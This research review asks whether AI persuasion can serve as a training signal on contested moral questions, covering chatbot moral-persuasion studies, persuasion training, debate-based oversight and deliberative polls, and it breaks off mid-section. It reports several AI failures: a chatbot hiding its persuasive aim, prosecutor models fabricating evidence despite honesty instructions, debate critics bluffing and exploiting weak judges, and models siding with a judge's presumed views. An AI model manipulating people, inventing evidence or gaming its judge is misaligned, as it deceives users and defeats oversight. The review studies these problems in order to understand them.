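An experiment can test whether an AI is equally good at persuading people of opposite views on a contested moral question, even though no answer key can show which view is right. Suppose an AI argues to one group that a doctor may lie to a dying patient, and argues to a similar group that the doctor may not. On a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible), the first group's average rating of the lie rises from 50 to 62 and the second group's falls from 50 to 38. Each argument shifts the average rating by 12 points. Trainers who tried only the first argument might take its success as a sign that the lie is permissible, even though the same AI could argue just as successfully that it is wrong.

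Ideally, researchers would make this comparison separately for each question. An AI might be able to raise approval of the lie by 18 points but lower it by only 6, and raise approval of payments to kidney donors by 6 points but lower it by 18. On average, it would move approval by 12 points in each direction, even though one side of each question was much easier to argue. The experiments so far pool several scenarios, so they can show that an AI can move people both ways, but they can't rule out that belief shifts carry some information about individual questions.

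### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scene again. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. In the other four, a second chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

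The persuasive chatbot's instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of a role. To make them more lenient, it asked about motives, pressure and whether the damage could be repaired. An honest adviser might raise any of these points, but the chatbot chose them to serve its hidden goal, so its influence wouldn't count as rational persuasion by Akbulut and colleagues' definition.

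| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter ratings | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient ratings | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| None (neutral topic) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up. The same people became stricter about some scenes and more lenient about others, depending on which way the chatbot pushed them. Among all 47 people who completed the follow-up, the shift towards leniency was slightly larger, with the average falling from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation.

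However, the direction depended on the participant's first rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and it chose at random if the rating was exactly 5. It therefore pushed everyone who didn't start at 5 towards the middle of the scale, and neither average crossed the midpoint. We don't know whether it could have moved someone from 7 to 9. It also drew people who disagreed about a scene closer together. A defender of persuasion-based scoring could say that the chatbot was correcting exaggerated judgements by raising points each person had overlooked.

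The rule also creates a statistical problem. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody argues with them. This regression to the mean looks the same as successful persuasion towards the middle. To check for it, Teng and colleagues examined the scenes that participants had rated but not discussed, grouped by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Those ratings didn't change significantly over the five minutes, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

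The two-week result is less secure. Ratings of undiscussed scenes that began above 5 drifted down over the two weeks, while ratings of the scenes the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly where it had left them, so the gap narrowed. Some of the later change would probably have happened without the chatbot, though Teng and colleagues describe its effect as strengthening over time.

Participants' moral views may have changed less than their new ratings suggest, since the chatbot had only a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment they said each wrongdoer deserved. The claim that nobody noticed the persuasion rests on participants finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is steering them, so asking participants whether they had noticed would have given better evidence.

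Another experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, the sacrifice means diverting the trolley onto another track, and in the footbridge version it means pushing a person into its path. After reading a language model's counterarguments, 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge case, but the difference was not significant. No participants read counterarguments from a human, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI was unusually persuasive.

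### Duties or consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to a fair test because they assigned the direction of persuasion at random. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and duties (deontology), and the other from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

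Counting how often people accept a harmful act would not reveal why they accept it, since they might care more about the results or less about the rules. Lyu and colleagues separated the two with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large overall benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify it, and both theories reject it. The standard calculation is:

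utilitarian score U = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected

duty score D = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and six of the ten high-benefit ones. Their U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and their D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If they later reject only three of the high-benefit harms, U doubles to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. Under this method, most of that change would count as a greater concern for results.

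The averages from the first study are in standardised units, where 0 is about the average of all the measurements and 1 is about one standard deviation:

| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

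The duty-based chatbot raised duty scores by 0.83, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.84. A developer who rewarded these systems for the size of the shift would have had almost no reason to prefer one moral theory to the other.

A second study, with 274 Americans, added a comparison group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The two chatbots again had effects of similar size. Duty scores were 0.63 higher with the duty-based chatbot than in the comparison group, and utilitarian scores were 0.61 higher with the utilitarian one. Reflection might explain part of the rise in duty scores, since *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people pay more attention to moral rules after reflecting on their reasons. But reflection alone can't explain Lyu and colleagues' results, because people who discussed the same dilemmas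 with the utilitarian chatbot did not become more duty-minded.

Participants in the second study then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The duty-based chatbot's effect on duty scores was associated with less willingness to vote for each one, including policies as politically different as abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who focus on duties avoid endorsing anything that might violate one, and so favour leaving the law as it is. The utilitarian chatbot's effect on utilitarian scores had no clear association with willingness to vote for any policy, perhaps because people who agree that results matter still disagree about what the results will be.

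The policy findings are less certain than the main result because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the duty scores. People whose duty scores rose may have differed from others in ways that also affected their politics. If the findings hold, a reward based only on the dilemmas would not reflect the change in people's views on abortion and gun control. Holland and colleagues raised a similar concern about debates that leave the judge with opinions on matters outside the debate.

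### What a lasting change shows

Two weeks after the conversations, people retained 72% of the increase in duty scores and 81% of the increase in utilitarian scores, so they had probably not just been agreeing with the chatbot to be polite. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the arguments. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may also have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, although the two-week gap makes this less likely.

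Persuasion can last without leading people to a correct answer. Trainers could reward only the belief shift that remains after a fortnight, in the hope that tricks wear off and good reasons last, but here the shifts towards both theories lasted. At most one theory can be right about the dilemmas on which they conflict, so either people sometimes kept a mistaken answer or there was no correct answer to keep. Carlsmith's imagined AI poses the same problem, because it could lead Ruth to either of two lasting conclusions about pig experiments.

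Moral judgements can also change without any persuasion. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgements at different times and found that any changes were hard to explain by people reconsidering their reasons. A delayed score therefore needs a comparison group even more than an immediate one, because a longer interval leaves more time for such changes.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, citing earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions disappeared within about three days. This is speculation, because neither experiment included a human persuader, and conforming to a group's rating is different from discussing a moral problem for five minutes.

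### Models arguing for their own opinions

A persuasion score could still be informative if an AI argued more successfully for some moral conclusions than for others. Carro and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in debates on moral and other subjective questions, but it reflected the AI debaters' own opinions, which they defended more persuasively than opposing views.

The researchers first asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 questions. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its opinion. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. Before some contests, they described to a model a judge who would probably disagree with its opinion, then let it choose which side to defend. For instance, one model put professional duty ahead of revenge, so they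 told it the judge was a vindictive person who sympathised with vigilantes.

The models often abandoned their own opinion for the one the judge seemed to hold, but they rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. The description was fictitious, because the same AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided every contest and was told to be objective. The models' choices therefore show what they expected to work. An AI that can choose its side and is rewarded for winning has good reason to find out what the judge thinks and argue for that.

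In both debate and consultancy, all four models were more persuasive when arguing for their own opinion than against it. However, when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, it tended to rate the argument against the model's own opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat was not told the models' opinions.

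Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To explain the second, they suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. They acknowledge that this explanation comes from research on people and may not apply to AI.

A simpler explanation for both results is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. Several of the remaining questions are hardly contested, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Dropping the questions on which models wavered probably made such cases more common. A model defending the bribe would need to argue harder and cite more evidence, and would still usually lose if the debate's judge opposed bribery from the start. Carro and colleagues also suspected that the judge's prior opinions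 swayed its verdicts, but they did not measure those opinions.

On either explanation, a persuasion score may just reflect the opinions the models already had. Suppose a developer's training leaves its models opposed to paying kidney donors. If two copies debate the question and a third judges, the side against payment will tend to win, either because the debaters argue it better or because the judge already believes it. Rewarding the winner then strengthens that opinion. A different developer could have got the opposite verdict by starting with different models, but to this developer, open argument would seem to have confirmed the view.

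Developers could test whether the models' own opinions decide the contest by giving the debaters or the judge the opposite opinion and repeating it. If the winner changed too, the score would reflect those opinions rather than the question being debated. Making each debater argue both sides, as some scoring rules require, would stop debaters from choosing the judge's side, but it would not remove a bias that the judge shares with both debaters.

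Human judges would reduce the problem, since they didn't go through the same training, but they would not remove it if models argue better for their own opinions. On factual questions, Jones and colleagues could not separate this possibility from true answers being easier to argue for. Moral questions like the one about bribery can't separate the two either, because nearly everyone would say the models' opinion is right.

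### How people respond to human moral arguments

Earlier research on human moral reasoning gives little reason to expect such large effects. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, against it, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons were only slightly more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones. People's first choices predicted their final choices far better than the reasons they read did. They also rated reasons more favourably when the reasons supported their first choice.

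*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) tested whether strong prior convictions explain why people keep their positions, using five issues that most people had thought about less, such as fracking and the gold standard. Each of 3,001 participants rated eight reasons for one side, eight for the other, or all sixteen. Most kept their position whichever reasons they read, and in many cases those who kept it became more confident, even after reading both sides.

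These participants read fixed lists of reasons, while the people in the chatbot studies had conversations in which the AI could answer their objections. Mercier also emphasises this difference. The results therefore don't show that an AI is better than a person at moral argument. A fair comparison would have a human and an AI discuss the same dilemmas under the same conditions.

Some reasons affect moral judgements even without a conversation. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) studied taboo violations, the kind of case in which Haidt's participants kept their view after running out of reasons. Drawing attention to harm that could have happened but didn't made people judge the acts more severely. Many of them were therefore responding to the risk, which suggests that their judgements depended on reasons more than they seemed to.

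The best evidence that moral argument can change behaviour comes from university teaching. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students between a class on the ethics of eating meat and a class on charitable giving. Each group read one article, could watch a video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in what students bought.

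It is unclear how much of this was due to the argument. The assigned article gave only the case against eating meat, and every teaching assistant who led a meat discussion was a vegetarian. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors think reason may have played a larger part. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the teaching assistants had a mix of diets and only half the students were shown a film of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. So the film wasn't needed to change opinions, but classmates and teachers may still have influenced them.

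Kumar and May (2023), in *Why Bother with Political Arguments?*, think it is a mistake to treat trust and reason as opposed. They think people take a moral argument seriously only if they trust and respect the person making it, so reasoning depends on trust to work. They compare dismissing moral reasoning because opponents resist it to calling a drug ineffective because patients refuse to take it. This is a good defence of moral argument, but it makes belief shift harder to interpret. A sound argument from a distrusted speaker may earn no reward, while an AI that has gained someone's trust may be rewarded whichever side it argues.

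The change in students' diets may not have lasted either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment that taught students in economics classes about meat's effects on the climate and their health. Meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% after the lesson, then returned to roughly their earlier level by the end of the academic year. The longest follow-up in the chatbot experiments was two weeks, which would have been too short to detect that return.

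The researchers chose meat partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good arguments should mostly push students in that direction. The classes are therefore a useful test of whether moral teaching works, but a poor guide to subjects on which philosophers are divided. No group took an equally persuasive class defending meat-eating, which might have moved students just as far the other way.

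## What happens when models are trained to change minds

The chatbots that shifted people's moral judgements were following written instructions, and nobody had trained them on the results. Rewarding a model for changing minds during training has a more lasting effect, because the model carries whatever habits earned the reward into later conversations. Researchers have trained some models to persuade alone and others to argue against an opponent, with different results. These experiments used criminal trials, political issues, short stories, code and maths, where researchers could check at least some of the claims, and none involved contested moral questions.

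### A prosecutor rewarded for belief shift

The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues shows most directly what happens when a model is rewarded for shifting beliefs and has no opponent. The researchers used 1,221 cases heard at the Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence, and set 100 aside for testing. The prosecutor, a small open model, could read the whole list, but the juror, a larger model, saw only what the prosecutor told it. They exchanged messages for three rounds, and the juror gave a probability of guilt after each. Apart from a small formatting bonus, the prosecutor was rewarded only for moving the juror towards conviction. Training compared several of its attempts at the same case and reinforced those that earned more reward.

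With the "stubborn" juror, which began at 0.1, the average shift rose over 100 training steps from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror therefore ended at 0.96 on average, so it must have finished below 0.5 in fewer than 8% of cases. By then its opinion was little help in telling strong cases from weak ones.

The smaller prosecutor had also gone from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. In a trial over a stolen bag of clothes, it told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist. The prosecutor had been instructed to be honest, but its reward did not depend on whether it was.

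Training against a more sceptical juror increased fabrication. The smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. If human listeners affect training in the same way, rewarding an AI for shifting firm moral convictions would encourage more fabrication than rewarding it for shifting weak ones. The courtroom training also made the same models fabricate substantially more, without further training, when they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient.

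The juror's instructions probably exaggerate the problem. The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed was true. A juror allowed to doubt the evidence would have rewarded inventing it less. Still, a person talking to a chatbot often has no practical way to check what it says.

### Good and bad arguments with the same reward

To find out which tactics worked, Wei and colleagues had a model search 8,800 courtroom transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 11 as illegitimate, including making up evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what probability to report. After allowing for differences between cases, these three were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief in guilt. Logical appeals were also associated with a high final belief.

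The reward could not distinguish between the two kinds of success. If a sound inference and an invented witness both raise the juror's belief by 0.2, they receive the same reward, and training favours whichever the model can produce more easily. Inventing a witness is usually easier, because a good inference requires suitable evidence. The associations don't prove that any one strategy changed the juror's mind, but they fit the changes during training, when the same three illegitimate strategies increased most.

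The classification is also lenient, since its 31 "aligned" strategies include appeals to fear and guilt, time pressure, and presenting information that confirms what someone already believes. Wei and colleagues took most of the list from earlier research and say that it doesn't cover every kind of misconduct. Akbulut and colleagues count playing on fear as manipulation, so the trained prosecutors might look even worse under their definition.

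### Knowing the rules and breaking them

A model may fabricate claims because it has lost track of the evidence, or it may make claims it can recognise as false. To distinguish the two, Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutors whether fabricated claims were true. Training made the models worse at recognising the fabrications, especially when asked mid-trial, so some of the false claims were mistakes rather than deliberate deception.

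The prosecutor learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly when trained to do so, but it still used about as many illegitimate strategies as before. Giving the models written definitions of every permitted and forbidden strategy reduced violations at first, but the effect weakened as training continued. The models sometimes recognised in their written reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it.

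Combining three measures worked best. The researchers gave the prosecutor the rules, trained it on examples of clean argument from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then subtracted points for each illegitimate strategy it used during the main training. Violations fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, while belief shift still rose by 31% and 49%. Without the penalties, the benefit of the clean examples shrank as training continued, although models trained on them still committed fewer violations than those that were not. With the penalties but not the examples, persuasiveness rose less. Coercion was easier to remove than distortion of the facts.

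These penalties depended on an auditor model that could detect the violations. On a sample of 30 transcripts, its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' 95% of the time. The same model had been fooled by the fabrications when it played the juror. It caught them as auditor mainly because it could see the full list of evidence. This suggests that a juror might have been much harder to fool if someone else in the courtroom had known the evidence and had a reason to point out fabrications.

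### Persuasion training with human listeners

A simulated juror may respond to arguments differently from a person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them of one side. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

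The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. In the second, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same procedure as choosing the best of a hundred arguments, except that it uses fewer candidates and predicts the shift instead of measuring it.

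| Training method, open models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Choosing replies by their predicted effect made the open models more persuasive and less accurate. It raised the effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial system. It added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Across all the methods tried, training after the initial stage raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations didn't reduce their accuracy, but it didn't make them significantly more persuasive either.

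Hackenburg and colleagues caution against concluding from this that false claims worked better than true ones, though it looks like a milder version of the courtroom result. A model they told to make things up made more inaccurate claims than a version told only to provide information, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies may have been a by-product of making more claims.

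The courtroom result plausibly differed because the prosecutor had a short list of evidence and a juror who needed overwhelming proof, so inventing a confession gave it something the real evidence lacked. A model discussing housing policy can draw on many true facts, so it gains less from making one up. An AI arguing about a particular dying patient might be closer to the prosecutor's position, because only a few facts are relevant.

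Inaccuracy matters even if it is only a by-product of rewarding belief shift. A trainer who wants accurate arguments would still get less accurate ones and could not detect the decline from the score.

### The advantage of saying more

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested different instructions for making models persuasive, and telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling them to be persuasive. This creates a difficulty for rewarding belief shift on moral questions. If facts change people's minds more than discussion of values does, an AI rewarded for changing minds will tend to argue about the factual parts of a dispute and not address the disagreement about values.

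Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared commercial AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

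The AI wrote almost instantly and averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Shorter messages differ in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims alone accounted for only 75%.

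Listeners were about as likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up whether few or many of the persuader's claims were false. They also reported learning as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These listeners would have been poor supervisors for an AI in training, because they gave credit for the number of claims without checking whether the claims were true.

Most of the persuasion did not last either. In the conversations the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A trainer who waited that long to calculate the reward would filter out much of the temporary agreement but have very little signal left to train on.

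### How an opponent changes the incentive

A simple calculation shows why an opponent might help. Suppose an invented fact raises a judge's belief by 0.2 if nobody challenges it, and lowers it by 0.3 if the other side exposes it. Let p be the probability of exposure:

expected gain from the invented fact = 0.2 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × p = 0.2 − 0.5p

A persuader arguing alone to a trusting judge has no chance of being exposed (p = 0), so inventing the fact gains it 0.2 every time. Against an opponent, inventing the fact no longer benefits the persuader once the chance of exposure passes 40%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate that an opponent deters only what it can expose. An opponent who knows the research can refute a false statistic about kidney donors much more easily than a misleading comparison between selling a kidney and selling one's labour.

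Khan and colleagues produced some of the early evidence for this effect in 2024. Their debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judges could not. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the version another model rated most convincing. As debaters became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate. When the researchers used the same method on consultants, who argued alone, accuracy fell because those defending wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending right ones. With the most persuasive models, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy.

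Falsehoods were unusually easy to expose in these debates because software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched, so a judge could ignore an invented passage. The experiment also selected from arguments the models could already write, rather than training them to write new ones.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to debate copies of itself on questions from the same collection of stories. The reward was the judge's confidence in the model's side. After this training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement, even though the consultants got better at persuading it.

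In another version, judges read cases from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a lone consultant, so much of debate's benefit came from seeing both sides. But these judges did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Training debaters did improve judges' accuracy, probably because debaters could read and answer each other's arguments.

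### Using debate to mark a model's work

In most of these debates, the researchers decided who would defend the wrong answer. Developers more often need to know whether an answer the model chose for itself is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate for that purpose. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge marked the solution right or wrong. The researchers did not use the marks to train a model, so the results show how good the reward would be before a model starts to exploit it.

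Adding the critic improved the judge's marking in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, and had no effect in the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful because accepting a wrong solution would teach the model to repeat it.

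In the successful pairings, unlike in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added maths problems and reported that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. With so few pairings, these findings are better read as hypotheses than as rules.

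The first condition is difficult to apply to morality. A developer can run code to check whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting faults in it. But to check whether the critic is better at spotting faulty reasoning about euthanasia, the developer would need to know which reasoning was faulty.

### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues used such a reward for full-scale training. In their maths experiment, one Gemini model played both the solver and the critic, and a weaker model judged. Each player's reward was its share of the judge's votes, so the critic received more whenever the judge rejected the solution. The researchers compared this solver with one trained without a critic and one trained directly on the reference answers.

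| Training signal | Peak share of correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge-only result and training on the answers (2.1 of 4.7 points before rounding). More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as the solver learned to exploit the judge. The judge's verdicts also tracked the correct answers for much longer with a critic. Someone with the reference answers can stop training when accuracy peaks, but on a moral question nobody would know when that was. A method that stays near its peak would therefore be especially valuable for moral questions, if the result carried over.

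Competition alone did not produce the benefit. In a preliminary test, the researchers showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, with no critic involved. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. A critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. Rewarding the preferred solution is therefore a poor substitute for a critic's reply, and the critic may have to keep learning as the solver finds new ways to exploit the judge.

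### What an opponent does not change

An opponent makes the solver more careful but does not become honest itself. The standard instructions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it raised trivial ambiguities in the question when it had no better objection. Training produced the same behaviour when the instructions were to make the strongest case against the solution. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors had ignored instructions to be honest in much the same way.

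Training on the reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but then learned to solve the problems correctly because correct solutions won more votes.

The calculation about invented facts also applies to the critic. It normally spoke last, so only the judge could catch a false objection. The standard judge worked through the maths carefully enough that letting the solver reply did not help further. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic came to rely mainly on bluffing. Letting the solver reply then raised accuracy close to the level achieved with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they had not trained their critic to win, so it had less incentive to bluff.

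Saying more also remained an advantage. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critics who went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a model trained through debate will probably exploit its judge unless the rules restrict it in some such way. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and moral objections often need even more room to set out a comparison and answer the obvious reply.

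Results can differ even between similar experiments. Kenton and colleagues describe how another group trained a solver and a critic on easier maths problems. The solver became more accurate there too, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to win with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the other group's model could already solve most of these problems before training, which they think is why that group limited the length of the model's reasoning.

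In maths, a developer might tolerate a dishonest critic, because users need the solution and don't have to see the debate. A dishonest critic is harder to accept when people want the arguments themselves, as they often do on moral questions. The same model also learned both roles, so a solver trained this way has practised making unfair objections as well as finding correct answers.

A critic has another advantage on moral questions. An able judge can check an objection to a correct maths solution and reject it. But a critic can nearly always find an objection to a view on kidney sales, and the judge may have no way to show that it fails. The solver would then learn to give whichever answer this judge finds hardest to criticise. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective areas, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

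Trainers could not reliably detect this from the win rate. The solver and the critic improve together, so each one's share of the votes can hold steady while both change their methods. In the maths experiment, comparison with the reference answers showed that the solver was still getting problems right. In a moral debate, a steady win rate could mean that both sides were reasoning better, or that they were becoming equally skilled at influencing the judge.

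## What opinion change in deliberative polls shows

A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change without rewarding anyone for changing them. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if they had the chance to study an issue properly. If the results show what people think after good reflection, developers could compare the opinion changes an AI causes with those results, even on questions that have no ground truth.

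### How a deliberative poll works

Participants answer a survey before they see the briefing. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the subject checks that the briefing is accurate and fair to each side. Organisers then assign people at random to small groups, where trained moderators raise the arguments for and against each proposal without revealing their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts with opposing views. At the end, participants answer the same survey again in private. Where possible, a comparison group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussion.

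Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, explain why they regard the new opinions as considered. One opinion among millions has so little effect that citizens have little reason to study an issue, and most people discuss politics with others like themselves. In a group of about a dozen, each opinion matters more, and people hear from the other side. Expecting to explain their views also gives them a reason to get things right instead of just defending their party. The groups take no votes and don't have to agree, which reduces the pressure to conform.

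These are good reasons to treat the result as legitimate, but a fair process can still lead people to a mistaken conclusion.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after, as did a comparison group of 844. On 26 of the proposals, the parties began far apart. At least 15% of one party had chosen 0 and at least 15% of the other had chosen 10, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on the same side of the scale as that group.

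| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

Some of these shifts were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together than in the comparison group, whose opinions hardly changed. On the Green New Deal, however, the gap between the parties grew slightly.

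Democrats and Republicans sometimes moved closer together by shifting in the same direction, with one party shifting further. On refugees, both parties became more welcoming, but Republicans moved further. On the savings bond, both became more opposed, but Democrats moved further.

The comparison group is especially important for people who began at an extreme, because regression to the mean would make many of them look more moderate in a second survey even without deliberation. On all 26 proposals in Dallas, participants who began at an extreme moderated more than the comparison group did.

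Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

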